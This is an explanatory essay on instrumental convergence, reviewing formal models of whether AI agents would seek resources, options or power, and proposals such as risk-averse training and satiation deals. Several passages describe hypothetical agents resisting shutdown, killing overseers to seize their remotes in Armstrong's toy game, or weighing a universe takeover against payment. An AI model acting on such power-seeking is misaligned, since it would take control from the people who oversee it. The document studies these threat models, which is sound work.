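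The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, compared with 33% each if there were no bias. Gallow also proves that each act in a choice among n has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. With three acts, for example, an act whose value is always close to average is best only when both rivals fall below average, which happens a quarter of the time.

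The second bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. In one example, Sia can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes whose values come from the same distribution, the first has a 10% chance of being the best, so Sia waits on the first day with 90% probability. Gallow distinguishes a *resolute* agent, which picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, from a *sophisticated* one, which predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and plans around that. Both tend to wait, although the size of the effect can differ in other cases.

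The third bias is toward keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. There are three possible results, since getting a with the old desires and getting a with the new ones count as different results. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, the best result requires keeping the old desires two times out of three. Gallow regards this as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

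### Why resources are missing from Gallow's list

Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. Better technology and greater intelligence may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what they will lead to. The bias toward more choices doesn't imply a bias toward gathering resources either, because having more resources isn't the same as having more choices.

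An agent can be biased toward an act that may give it many more choices, even if that act may also kill it. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. Most of the plans open to Sia start with a round of roulette, so Gallow concludes that a resolute Sia is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

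In comments on an earlier draft of Gallow's paper, Jeremy Gillen objected that none of the models included anything like gathering resources or improving technology. He proposed an environment with a million time steps, in which an agent can make small edits to the state of the world or first improve its technology and then make larger edits. Gallow's result about pairs implies that one particular plan of a million small edits is as likely to beat one particular plan that begins by improving technology as to lose to it. But an observer wants to know how the best plan overall begins, and Gillen pointed out that almost all optimal plans could begin by improving technology even if every pair of plans is evenly matched.

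The game with ten prizes shows that he is right about the logic. Any two plans are evenly matched, but nine of the ten begin by waiting. Gallow replied that Gillen's environment involves two opposing biases. More plans begin with the act that opens up later choices, but those plans may leave more to chance. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger. Gillen thought the number of actions could stay the same after the improvement, in which case neither bias would apply and only the advantage of larger edits would remain. Neither calculated the result.

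In the published paper, Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. An act can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either.

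### The assumption that separates them

Gallow and Tarsney both study expected-utility maximizers with random goals, and both find that such agents lean toward keeping more options. Neither claims that people will build agents with random goals. Tarsney accepts that it may be impossible to predict a choice with trade-offs without knowing more about the agent's goals, and Gallow says that the answer often depends on which decision the agent faces.

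Tarsney and Gallow differ over resources because Tarsney is willing to assume that an agent with more resources could get every result it could have got without them, and improve on it. This assumption makes sense only if outcomes don't record whether the agent gathered the resources. Gallow argues that in the real world they should. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take people's atoms, and a model shouldn't exclude that preference from the start. But if every outcome records what the agent did, gathering and not gathering lead to entirely different sets of outcomes, so neither set can include the other, let alone surround it.

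In the second row of the table, an agent without resources faces an even lottery over the library, the pool and the park, while an agent with resources can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2. If utility depends only on the destination, every agent with random utilities gathers resources. The result changes if "library after gathering" and "library without gathering" are separate outcomes, and likewise for the pool and the park. If the agent's six utilities are then independent, uniform draws between 0 and 1, it gathers only about 60% of the time.

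The lower figure, however, depends on a strange agent whose opinion of a library built after gathering has nothing to do with its opinion of the same library built without gathering. An agent that cared mainly about the building, and only a little about how it was built, would gather far more often. Tarsney accepts that some agents may be averse to seeking power, which would rule out absolute convergence. He suspects that strict convergence might survive, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

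In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite both papers and say that the issue "remains under investigation". They suggest making progress by assuming more about the environment AI systems will face. For example, a desire for self-preservation or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly destroyed and replaced these systems and frustrated most of their goals.

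### When near-absolute power is within reach

An agent's choice is easier to predict if one branch offers almost complete control. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No position is better for an expected-utility maximizer, and absolute power is strictly better than any position in which the agent can't guarantee one of its favourite outcomes. Real agents will probably never have absolute power, but the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility.

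An agent with absolute power no longer has to choose between avoiding the worst outcome and raising the chance of the best. In the example with four outcomes, absolute power is worth 1 to any agent, whether it is easy or hard to please. The easy-to-please agent gains nothing from it, because it could already get 1 by ruling out the outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent could previously get at most 1/2.

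Complete control is attractive even if each outcome includes how the agent reached it. Suppose that gathering lets an agent choose any of the town's three buildings for certain, that not gathering gives it an equal chance of each, and that all six utilities are again independent draws between 0 and 1. The agent then gathers with probability 5/6. With ten buildings instead of three, the probability is above 99%.

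Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most expected-utility maximizers, unless their prospects are already very good without it or they would have to risk or give up a great deal to seek it. He thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like today's. His reasons are that even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and that pursuing power carries great risks and rules out other things they might want, such as a quiet private life.

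## When gathering early pays: growth, patience and risk

Pursuing power takes time and carries risks, and the models so far hardly account for the time. In the regions model only the final state counts, so the agent has no reason to hurry. Omohundro's reason for gathering resources early was that an agent can then use them for longer. A model with two actions is enough to work out when this is a good reason.

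### Growing first and producing later

Suppose a paperclip maker starts with one unit of capacity. In each period it does one of two things:

- It grows, which multiplies its capacity by 1.4.
- It produces, which yields one unit of paperclips per unit of capacity and leaves its capacity unchanged.

The agent has ten periods and values only its total output, so capacity left over at the end is worth nothing. If it expands its capacity for g periods and produces for the rest, it makes 1.4^g × (10 − g) units.

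| Periods of growth | Capacity reached | Periods of production | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 8 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 6 | 23.0 |
| 6 | 7.53 | 4 | 30.1 |
| 7 | 10.54 | 3 | 31.6 |
| 8 | 14.76 | 2 | 29.5 |
| 9 | 20.66 | 1 | 20.7 |

The best plan is to grow for seven periods and produce for three, which yields about 31.6 units.

The best plan does all its growing before it produces anything. Suppose an agent with capacity k produces in one period and grows in the next. It makes k units and ends with capacity 1.4k. If it grows first and then produces, it makes 1.4k units and ends with the same capacity. The same swap improves any plan that grows right after producing.

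To find when the agent should stop, let n be the number of periods left, including the present one. For each unit of capacity, producing throughout yields n units, and growing once before producing yields 1.4(n − 1). Growing is better when

1.4(n − 1) > n, or n > 3.5.

Growth is therefore worthwhile only while at least four periods remain. With a return of 10% per period instead of 40%, it would be worthwhile only while at least twelve remained, and an agent with ten periods would never grow.

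When the agent grows, it permanently gives up the output it could have made in the early periods. An agent that wants one unit of paperclips in the first period and has no use for any later ones should produce immediately.

### The same plan in growth economics

Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1928 Frank Ramsey asked how much of its output a society should save, and later economists built a theory of optimal growth on his answer. Shell (1968), in *Applications of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle to Economics*, solved a version in which a planner maximizes discounted consumption per worker over a finite period. At each moment, the planner should invest everything if a little more capital is worth more than consuming the same amount, and invest nothing if it is worth less.

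The paperclip maker can make the same comparison. For each unit of capacity, growing for one period reduces output by one unit now and raises it by 0.4 units in each of the n − 1 periods that follow. So growing increases total output when 0.4(n − 1) is greater than 1, which is the rule above.

In Shell's economy, unlike the paperclip maker's, each addition to capital adds less output than the one before. A planner who starts with little capital invests everything until capital per worker reaches a certain level, then holds it there. Near the end, the planner adjusts capital to the amount the plan requires for people living afterward. If that amount is below the steady level, the planner stops investing and lets capital run down. As the planning period gets longer, the fraction of it spent away from the steady level approaches zero.

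Economists call this a *turnpike theorem*, after the American word for a toll road. A driver with a long way to go will take the fast road for most of the journey, even if it isn't the most direct route. Cass (1966), in *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation*, had already proved a theorem of this kind for a finite planning period.

An earlier turnpike result, from the 1950s, is closer to instrumental convergence. If planners start with the same stocks but want different final mixes of goods, and have long enough, they all spend most of their time near the one mix of capital goods that grows fastest. Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory as a precedent for their work, citing McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976). But the planners in these theorems all want goods that the growing economy produces, so the results give no reason to expect the same behaviour from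 an agent that wants a lake left undisturbed.

A model in continuous time comes very close to the paperclip maker's. Vu, Kaya and Nguyen (2023), in *Solution to an Open Question about Optimal Economic Growth Models*, completed its solution. Output is always A times capital, the labour force grows at rate σ, and the planner discounts at rate λ. If A is no greater than σ + λ, the planner should never invest. If A is greater, the planner should invest everything until a fixed time before the end and nothing after that. The length of this last stage is

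ρ = ln(A / (A − σ − λ)) / (σ + λ).

With A = 0.4, ρ is about 3.5 periods when σ + λ is 0.2, and it falls toward 2.5 as σ + λ approaches zero. A longer planning period lengthens the investing stage but not the last stage. If the planning period is no longer than ρ, the planner never invests.

The sudden switch from investing everything to investing nothing depends on valuing each extra unit of output equally. One contributor to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the record of a 1963 meeting at the Vatican, thought such jumps went against common sense. They attributed the jumps partly to simplifications such as having only one commodity, but expected milder jumps to remain in more elaborate models as long as utility stayed linear. An agent that wanted some paperclips in every period would instead produce a few while it grew.

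### Discounting

So far the paperclip maker has been perfectly patient. With a discount factor γ, one more period of growth pays when

0.4 × (γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)) > 1.

| Discount factor | Fewest periods left for growth to pay | Periods of growth out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.7 | Growth never pays | 0 |

With an endless horizon, a period of growth delays all later output by one period and makes it 1.4 times as large, so it multiplies the value of the plan by 1.4γ, where γ is the discount factor. Growing first is better only if γ is above 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent with a lower discount factor should produce at once.

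Impatience weakens the tendencies in the Markov models too. Turner and colleagues point out that if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent with a discount factor of 0 is as likely to enter the left room on their map as the right one.

A discount factor can represent danger as well as impatience. If there is a 10% chance each period that someone will permanently switch off the paperclip maker, output planned for the next period has a 90% chance of being made, so a perfectly patient agent behaves like one with a discount factor of 0.9. If the chance is above about 29% per period, the agent should produce at once. Cappelen and colleagues suggested that constantly destroying AI systems could make a desire for power more dangerous. In this model, frequent shutdowns make gathering less attractive, unless the agent can use what it gathers to prevent them.

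### An endless horizon with no best plan

Suppose the horizon is endless and the discount factor is 0.9. Producing from the start is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Growing for one period first is worth 12.6, growing for ten about 101, and growing for twenty about 1,017. Whenever the agent plans to stop growing, it would do better to wait one more period. But if it waits forever, it makes no paperclips, which is the worst possible result.

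Alternating between growth and production doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent grows for two periods, produces for one, and repeats. Each batch of paperclips is worth 1.4² × 0.9³, or about 1.43, times as much as the previous one, so the total grows without limit. The agent could still improve on this plan by growing instead of making the first batch. It would fall behind at first, but every later batch would be 40% larger, so it would overtake the original plan and stay ahead. The same change improves any plan whose total grows without limit, so no plan is optimal.

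In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock described a simpler case, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. EverBetter Wine improves forever, so there is no best day to drink it.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a related puzzle. A man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending one day in Hell. Every evening God offers him the same deal. He accepts each time and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The paperclip maker makes the same mistake if it keeps comparing "produce from now on" with "grow once more, then produce from now on".

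An agent that could bind itself to a stopping date would avoid this trap, but no date would be best. If its utility had an upper limit, it could choose a date so late that waiting longer would add almost nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues note that this advice fails without a limit, since no utility, however large, is close to the best. They suggest ranking the choices instead of asking which one is rational.

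In such a case there is no optimal policy, so "the optimal policy gathers resources" doesn't describe anything. "Every optimal policy gathers resources" is vacuously true, but so is "no optimal policy gathers resources." We can still say that for any plan that stops growing at some point, a plan that grows for longer is better. But to predict what the agent will do, an observer would also have to know how it chooses a stopping date, which its utility function and discount factor don't determine.

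The theorems in earlier sections avoid this problem because their models are finite. Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, which guarantees that every reward function has an optimal policy. By contrast, the paperclip maker's capacity can take infinitely many values. If capacity had a maximum, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and an endless horizon would grow until it reached or came close to that maximum, then produce. *Solution Existence Theorems for Finite Horizon Optimal Economic Growth Problems* (2020) proves that a finite horizon also guarantees a best plan under mild conditions, including when output is proportional to capital and utility is linear.

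Diminishing returns can have the same effect. In *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965), the economist Koopmans studied an endless future in which extra capital adds less and less output. He found that an optimal path exists when the planner gives welfare per head equal weight at all dates, but not when later dates get more weight than earlier ones. He concluded that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". For example, if a population grows forever, counting every person equally gives later dates more weight, because more people are alive then, so no optimal path exists.

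### How much risk growth is worth

So far, the paperclip maker's growth plan has also been certain to succeed. Suppose instead that the plan fails with probability p and leaves it with nothing. In the ten-period version, the paperclip maker can make 10 units safely or try the growth plan, which yields 31.6 units if it succeeds.

A risk-neutral agent, which values each extra unit equally, should try if (1 − p) × 31.6 is more than 10, so it accepts up to about a 68% chance of failure. If the agent's utility is the square root of its output, it compares (1 − p) × 5.62 with 3.16 and accepts up to about 44%. If its utility is the logarithm of its output, ending with nothing is infinitely bad, so it accepts no risk of that. An agent that needs only 10 units gains nothing by trying.

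Tarsney describes a general form of this choice, in which an agent can either take a weaker position for certain or run a risk p of a bad outcome for the chance of a stronger position. If the stronger position surrounds the weaker one, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will run the risk when p is small enough. If it merely includes the weaker one, some agents will run the risk, but others won't because they have no use for the extra options.

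How small p has to be depends on the agent's goal:

highest acceptable p = (value of stronger position − value of weaker position) / (value of stronger position − value of bad outcome).

In the earlier example of the town, the weaker position gives the library, the pool and the skate park a one in three chance each, and the stronger one lets the agent raise any one of them to one in two. Suppose the bad outcome is an empty plot, worth 0. An agent that values only the library will accept up to a one in three chance of an empty plot for the stronger position. An agent that is equally happy with the library or the pool, and gets nothing from the skate park, will accept at most a one in nine chance, because it already has a good chance of getting something it likes. An observer who knows only that an agent will take some risk for more power therefore can't tell whether it will take a 20% risk.

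The 68% figure is also for a single risk of ruin that covers the whole plan. Suppose instead that each period of growth carries its own 10% chance of ruin. A risk-neutral agent should then grow for six periods instead of seven, for an expected output of about 16 units and a 47% chance of ending with nothing. If the chance of ruin were above about 21% per period, the agent shouldn't grow at all.

Whether an agent should try to grow now also depends on whether the chance will come again. If a single attempt now has a 50% chance of failing, a risk-neutral agent with no second opportunity should take it, since half of 31.6 is more than 10. But if the agent could produce for one period and then make an attempt with only a 10% chance of failure, waiting would be worth about 21.3 units, compared with 15.8 for trying immediately. If a rival were about to take the resources, the agent would no longer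 have this reason to wait.

### What tests of AI systems show about risk and patience

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle such choices. They asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and looked for the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. A risk-neutral agent would be indifferent at 10 tokens, and one with square-root utility at 5. The amount was about 7.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and about 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk neutral. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse, and its answers depended more on how they presented the choice.

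A paperclip maker that made choices the way GPT-5.6 did would accept a risk of about 68%. But Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, and a gamble for power might involve a small chance of an enormous gain or loss. They also caution that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts as an agent.

Changing an agent's attitude to risk may also change its patience. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to make AI systems risk averse so that people could more easily reach cooperative arrangements with them. The training also increased the models' preference for immediate rewards. Both effects would discourage growth in the ten-period model, but the paper advises against relying on such training for safety until researchers understand how risk aversion and impatience are linked.

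*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measures the patience of language models with a standard questionnaire that offers a smaller payment now or a larger one later. The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. At these rates, a person would wait about a month for a payment 40% larger, and the models at least 80 days. Whether the models are patient enough for growth to be worth the wait depends on how long resources take to grow by 40%.

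These answers may not show what a model would do with resources of its own. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model wrote that it had no preferences about money or time and had estimated how impatient a typical person would be. That explanation could also be wrong, but a model that imitates human answers on a questionnaire may not be as impatient as a person when it runs a factory.

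A low discount factor is also different from an inability to plan far ahead. Suppose the paperclip maker values all ten periods equally but can only consider the present period and the next two. Growing first raises total output only over four or more periods, so it produces from the start and makes 10 units, just like an agent with a discount factor of 0.7. If it could consider one more period, it would grow for seven periods and make 31.6 units, as many as an agent that could consider all the remaining periods. With an endless horizon, an agent that considers four periods at a time would never make anything, because in every period it would plan to grow now and start producing in the next.

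A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can also compensate with a rule of thumb. Chess programs that can't search as far as checkmate count the pieces each side has left, so they value material even when they have no specific plan for it. The paperclip maker could likewise add capacity because capacity usually turns out to be useful. Such a rule wouldn't help an agent with a discount factor of 0.7, because its choice is already the best one under its own objective.

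Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could reason about a deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some of the choices had a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. With a deadline set, Qwen3-4B, the small open model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time. Only frontier models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, and some of the smaller frontier models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

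Qwen3-4B often chose between sums by the position of the options, so its choice of a later sum isn't reliable evidence of patience. The choice of an immediate payoff is just as easy to misread. An impatient agent will still take the immediate payoff if its planning improves, but an agent that takes it because it can't see far enough ahead may start gathering resources as soon as it plans better.

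## How much is gathered, and at whose expense

The growth model shows when an agent should gather and when it should stop, but nobody else lives in it, so nobody loses anything when the agent grows. In the real world, the danger depends on how much an agent takes and from whom. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as money or power, would help with a wide range of final goals.
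- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Earning a salary is an example of Goal Pursuit, but Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows how far Goal Pursuit can be from the catastrophic kind. Very few people try to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

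| Model | Claim it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| First-move choice | Part of Goal Realization: permission to gather does no harm | Whether the agent uses the permission |
| Regions | Goal Pursuit, for one utility function at a time | How many agents have such a utility function |
| Bit Universe | Pursuit to an extreme degree, for an agent indifferent to a region | How many agents are indifferent |
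| Permuted rewards | Goal Pursuit, for options | Whether keeping options open means gathering resources |
| Decision trees | Goal Pursuit, for a wider range of lotteries | Whether resources widen the range |
| Growth | Goal Pursuit, for patient agents that want more output | Whether anyone else loses |

In the Bit Universe, one kind of agent takes nearly everything from a region. The permutation counts cover a wide range of goals. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires both results at once, and none of the models provides both.

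Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting", or answering a different question, because their shutdown result concerns agents that are already doing harm. He accepts that the result would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents saw disempowering everyone as necessary to avoid shutdown, but showing that they do would take a separate argument.

An agent can also have slightly wrong values without being dangerous. Thorstad's example is a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. He describes two faults that would be serious enough to make an agent dangerous. It might put far too little weight on people losing power, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss.

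Suppose an agent considers disempowering humanity as bad as losing 10^40 paperclips. If it could make 10^55, Yudkowsky's figure for an unopposed maximizer, its concern for humanity would barely affect its decision. If it had no use for more than 10^30, no number of paperclips could outweigh that concern. Whether the agent would disempower humanity to make more paperclips therefore depends partly on whether extra paperclips ever stop adding value.

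### Whether one more joule always helps

According to Arbital, an agent would use every joule of energy it could reach if, for every plan, another plan used one more joule and had a higher expected utility. If the supply of energy is finite, this can hold only for plans that leave some of it unused. The best plan then uses all of it, because otherwise another plan would be better. If the supply is unlimited, there is no best plan, as with the wine that improves forever.

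A paperclip maximizer seems to meet the condition, since it can turn extra energy into extra paperclips. Arbital argues that an agent that only wants a button to stay pressed meets it too. If the button already has a 0.999 probability of staying pressed, the agent could use another star's energy to raise that to 0.9999, and it could always get a little closer to 1.

The condition doesn't depend on how much the extra joule helps, but that amount matters a great deal once gathering has a downside. Suppose each star an agent takes carries a one-in-a-million risk of an accident that releases the button or, for the paperclip maker, destroys all its paperclips.

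For the button, suppose the chance of failure starts at 1 in 1,000 and each star cuts it by a factor of ten. After three stars, the chance is 1 in a million. A fourth would reduce it by 0.9 in a million, which is less than the risk of taking that star, so the agent should stop at three. The paperclip maker gets the same number of paperclips from every star, so it should continue until it has about a million stars, when the risk to what it already has cancels the gain from one more.

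### Goals that can be met

An agent whose goal has an upper limit can still benefit from gathering more when success is uncertain. Suppose an agent wants at least ten good jars of jam at the end of winter and gains nothing from an eleventh. Each jar has a 10% chance of spoiling, independently of the others. If the agent makes ten jars, it has a 35% chance of success. With 12 jars the chance is 89%, and with 15 it is 99.8%. No number of jars makes success certain, so if making more jam has no downside, the agent always has a reason to make more.

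A small penalty is enough to stop the agent from making more jars. If success is worth 1 and each jar carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent should make the sixteenth jar but not the seventeenth.

An *impact penalty* lowers an agent's utility according to how much it changes the world. According to Arbital, an agent with such a penalty might gather only the minimum if it can also achieve its goal, such as the jam goal, in a limited region of space and time with limited effort. A penalty may do nothing to restrain an agent whose goal has no upper limit. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the energy to make it carries a penalty of 0.5, each new paperclip adds a net 0.5, however many the agent has already made.

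According to Arbital, most utility functions written in a simple language probably lack this combination of properties. Designers would have to build it in deliberately, and if they failed, the agent would probably keep gathering. The penalty would also have to cover the right things. An agent that values having an off-switch might still build successors without one. Similarly, a penalty on jars the agent makes itself wouldn't stop it from paying a neighbour to make them.

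Another proposal is to build agents that carry out any plan that passes a certain threshold, instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon suggested this approach in 1956 and called it *satisficing*. With a threshold of 95%, the jam-maker could make 13 jars, which would succeed about 97% of the time. But it could also buy every orchard in the county and make ten thousand jars, since that plan passes as well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that an agent could also pass its threshold by building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal, and the threshold wouldn't restrain the second agent.

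*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests giving AI systems what they want when this takes few resources, so that they might concentrate on being helpful. It treats this as a fallback, since avoiding unintended motivations in the first place would be better. The jam example suggests that such an offer should include a guarantee. An agent given ten jars would still have reason to gather more in case some spoiled, but a reliable promise to replace any bad jar would remove most of that reason.

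### Agents that won't gamble for more

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to get less and less value from each additional resource. Its main example is an agent with wealth of w dollars and the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

More wealth is always better for this agent, but $1,000 already brings its utility within 0.0001 of the maximum.

Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. People offer to pay it x dollars if it cooperates, and it thinks they are 51% likely to keep their promise. Attempting a takeover is worth almost exactly 0.5, while cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperating is better once x reaches about $394. Forethought calculates that this is about 10 cents a day if the agent discounts future payments at 10% a year. A risk-neutral agent would want more than 98% of the universe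 in return for cooperating.

More generally, if the agent expects a takeover to succeed with probability p and people to pay with probability q, the payment must exceed

100 × ln(q / (q − p)) dollars.

With q at 0.95 and p at 0.5, $75 is enough. The necessary payment grows without limit as p approaches q, and if p is at least q, even an enormous payment is not enough. Forethought accepts that the method would fail with an agent almost certain of victory, and recommends making deals earlier, with less powerful systems.

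Making an agent more risk averse can also backfire. If the 0.01 in the utility function were 0.1, the agent would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

An agent with either utility function would still take resources that were free and safe, because it always prefers more to less. In a forum discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, a commenter suggested that such agents might also accept deals until AIs took over.

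*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports an early test of whether training can produce this attitude. The researchers wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to act as though it were always in their instructions. The two Gemma models behaved almost as intended by this method, nearly matching models that were given the description. The two Qwen models improved less on the standard test. But when the researchers changed the format, for example by asking models to act through a software tool, the best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, while models trained directly on the standard questions did so 46% to 57% of the time. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on questions that tested whether it had learned the intended degree of risk aversion.

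An agent's situation can change how it treats risk even if its goal stays the same. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents that may have to stop when their resources run out, and finds that this can make them avoid risks or seek them. Suppose an agent needs at least 5 units at the end of the day to continue. It should refuse to bet 2 units on a coin toss if it has 6, but accept if it has 3, because winning is then its only chance of reaching 5. Keeping an agent short of resources could therefore make it more willing to gamble for them.

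### Trading or taking

Some critics of Omohundro and Bostrom expected trade to keep powerful AI systems peaceful without any special training. Hall argued in 2007 that such systems would behave ethically to gain from trade and comparative advantage, which lets each side specialize in what it gives up least to produce. Waser likewise thought cooperation would help with most goals.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply, much as Yudkowsky did about property rights, that an agent will trade only while it gains more by trading than by taking. They consider Waser's view reasonable as long as the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But the agent might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. It could then, for example, spread robotic laboratories over the biosphere, and people couldn't stop it. If that brought in far more than trade did, the agent would do it unless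 its utility function gave it a reason not to.

Comparative advantage doesn't resolve this objection. Suppose people sell an agent 10 units of energy a year from land that would yield 100 if the agent covered it with solar panels. Even if people charged almost nothing, trading would be better for the agent only if taking and holding the land used more than 90 units a year.

Tipler was optimistic for a different reason. He thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful energy elsewhere wouldn't protect people, because Earth's own energy is also worth collecting. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives around 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds around 10^8 joules in living matter, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. They doubt that a far more capable agent would find the biosphere unprofitable,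 since people already extract a surplus from it.

Tipler is right about the proportions, since the sunlight that reaches Earth's land is only about one part in twenty billion of the Sun's output. But a paperclip maker that could use every joule would want that energy too.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't formally prove any of these claims about trade. Only the agent makes plans in their regions model, so the model can't show how much would be lost in a conflict.

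### Small worlds with several agents

Stuart Armstrong worked through a game with several decision-makers in *Toy model*, a forum post about convergent instrumental goals. Two weak overseers want exactly one box pushed onto a marked square. One has a remote control that turns other agents off, and the other has one that changes their goals. An agent that runs over an overseer gets the remote. There are also winged shoes that make an agent faster and a crystal ball that helps it predict what others will do. Armstrong considered how four more capable agents would treat the overseers:

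- An agent that wants as many boxes as possible on the square would kill them, because they want only one box there.
- An agent with the opposite goal would kill them if they could move boxes or build other agents that could.
- An agent that wants exactly one box there would kill them if it could do so safely and there was any chance of their shutting it down too soon.
- An agent that wants to keep the overseers safe would kill one of them if this protected the other from a likely danger.

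The one-box agent has a capped goal and agrees completely with the overseers about the result. Its only reason to kill them would be to make success more certain.

Armstrong called these results "only mildly supportive" of convergence, because the agents' behaviour depended so much on the situation. He then put all four agents in the game together and supposed that the overseers occasionally pressed buttons at random. Three of the agents would now want to kill both overseers and take the remotes, and the agent that protects overseers would want to kill one. Armstrong concluded that richer and more competitive environments push more agents toward the same behaviour. He didn't work out how the agents would negotiate, so the example shows what each would want to do but not what would happen.

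Stavrianos, who studied the case of several agents under Turner's mentorship, wrote that it had been unclear how to formalize the intuition that most sufficiently advanced agents would fight over resources. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, tried to extend Turner's measure of power to two agents in a 31-cell maze. The first agent represents a human and learns to pursue many different reward functions. Its policies then stay fixed while the second agent, which represents an AI, learns the best way to pursue its own rewards. The two agents' reward functions are unrelated.

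Harris and Suo calculated both agents' power for every combination of positions, then measured the correlation between the two agents' values. A correlation of −1 would mean that the agents' interests in these positions were exactly opposed, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

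In all four cases, positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less. When the agents couldn't share a cell, this opposition weakened for impatient agents, because both had less power when they stood next to each other, but it strengthened for patient agents. The AI had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, an advantage that appeared fairly suddenly at discount factors somewhere above 0.9.

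The agents' interests conflict even when they can walk through each other, because each state of this maze records both agents' positions and has its own random reward. Each agent's reward therefore depends on where the other one is. If rewards depended only on an agent's own position and the agents couldn't block each other, neither would have a reason to mind where the other went. The human's policies are fixed, so the human can't resist or bargain once the AI has learned, and the experiment can't show how such responses would affect the AI's choices.

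### When giving up the power to gather pays

Option inclusion can fail when other people react to an agent's permission to gather. Suppose an agent depends on a town's electricity. The agent first either keeps its mining machines or dismantles them in public. The town then either shares its electricity or cuts the agent off. If the agent has kept its machines and the town shares, the agent can trade peacefully or seize the town's land.

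| Machines | Town's choice | Agent's next move | Value to agent | Value to town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantled | Share | Trade | 6 | 6 |
| Dismantled | Cut off | None | 1 | 3 |
| Kept | Share | Trade | 6 | 6 |
| Kept | Share | Seize land | 10 | 0 |
| Kept | Cut off | None | 3 | 3 |

If the agent keeps its machines and the town shares, the agent will seize the land, because it gets 10 that way instead of 6. The town can work this out, so it will cut the agent off and get 3 instead of 0. The agent also gets 3. If the agent dismantles the machines, the town has no reason to cut it off, and both get 6. The agent should therefore give up its power to gather, although keeping the machines would be at least as good if the town's choice were fixed.

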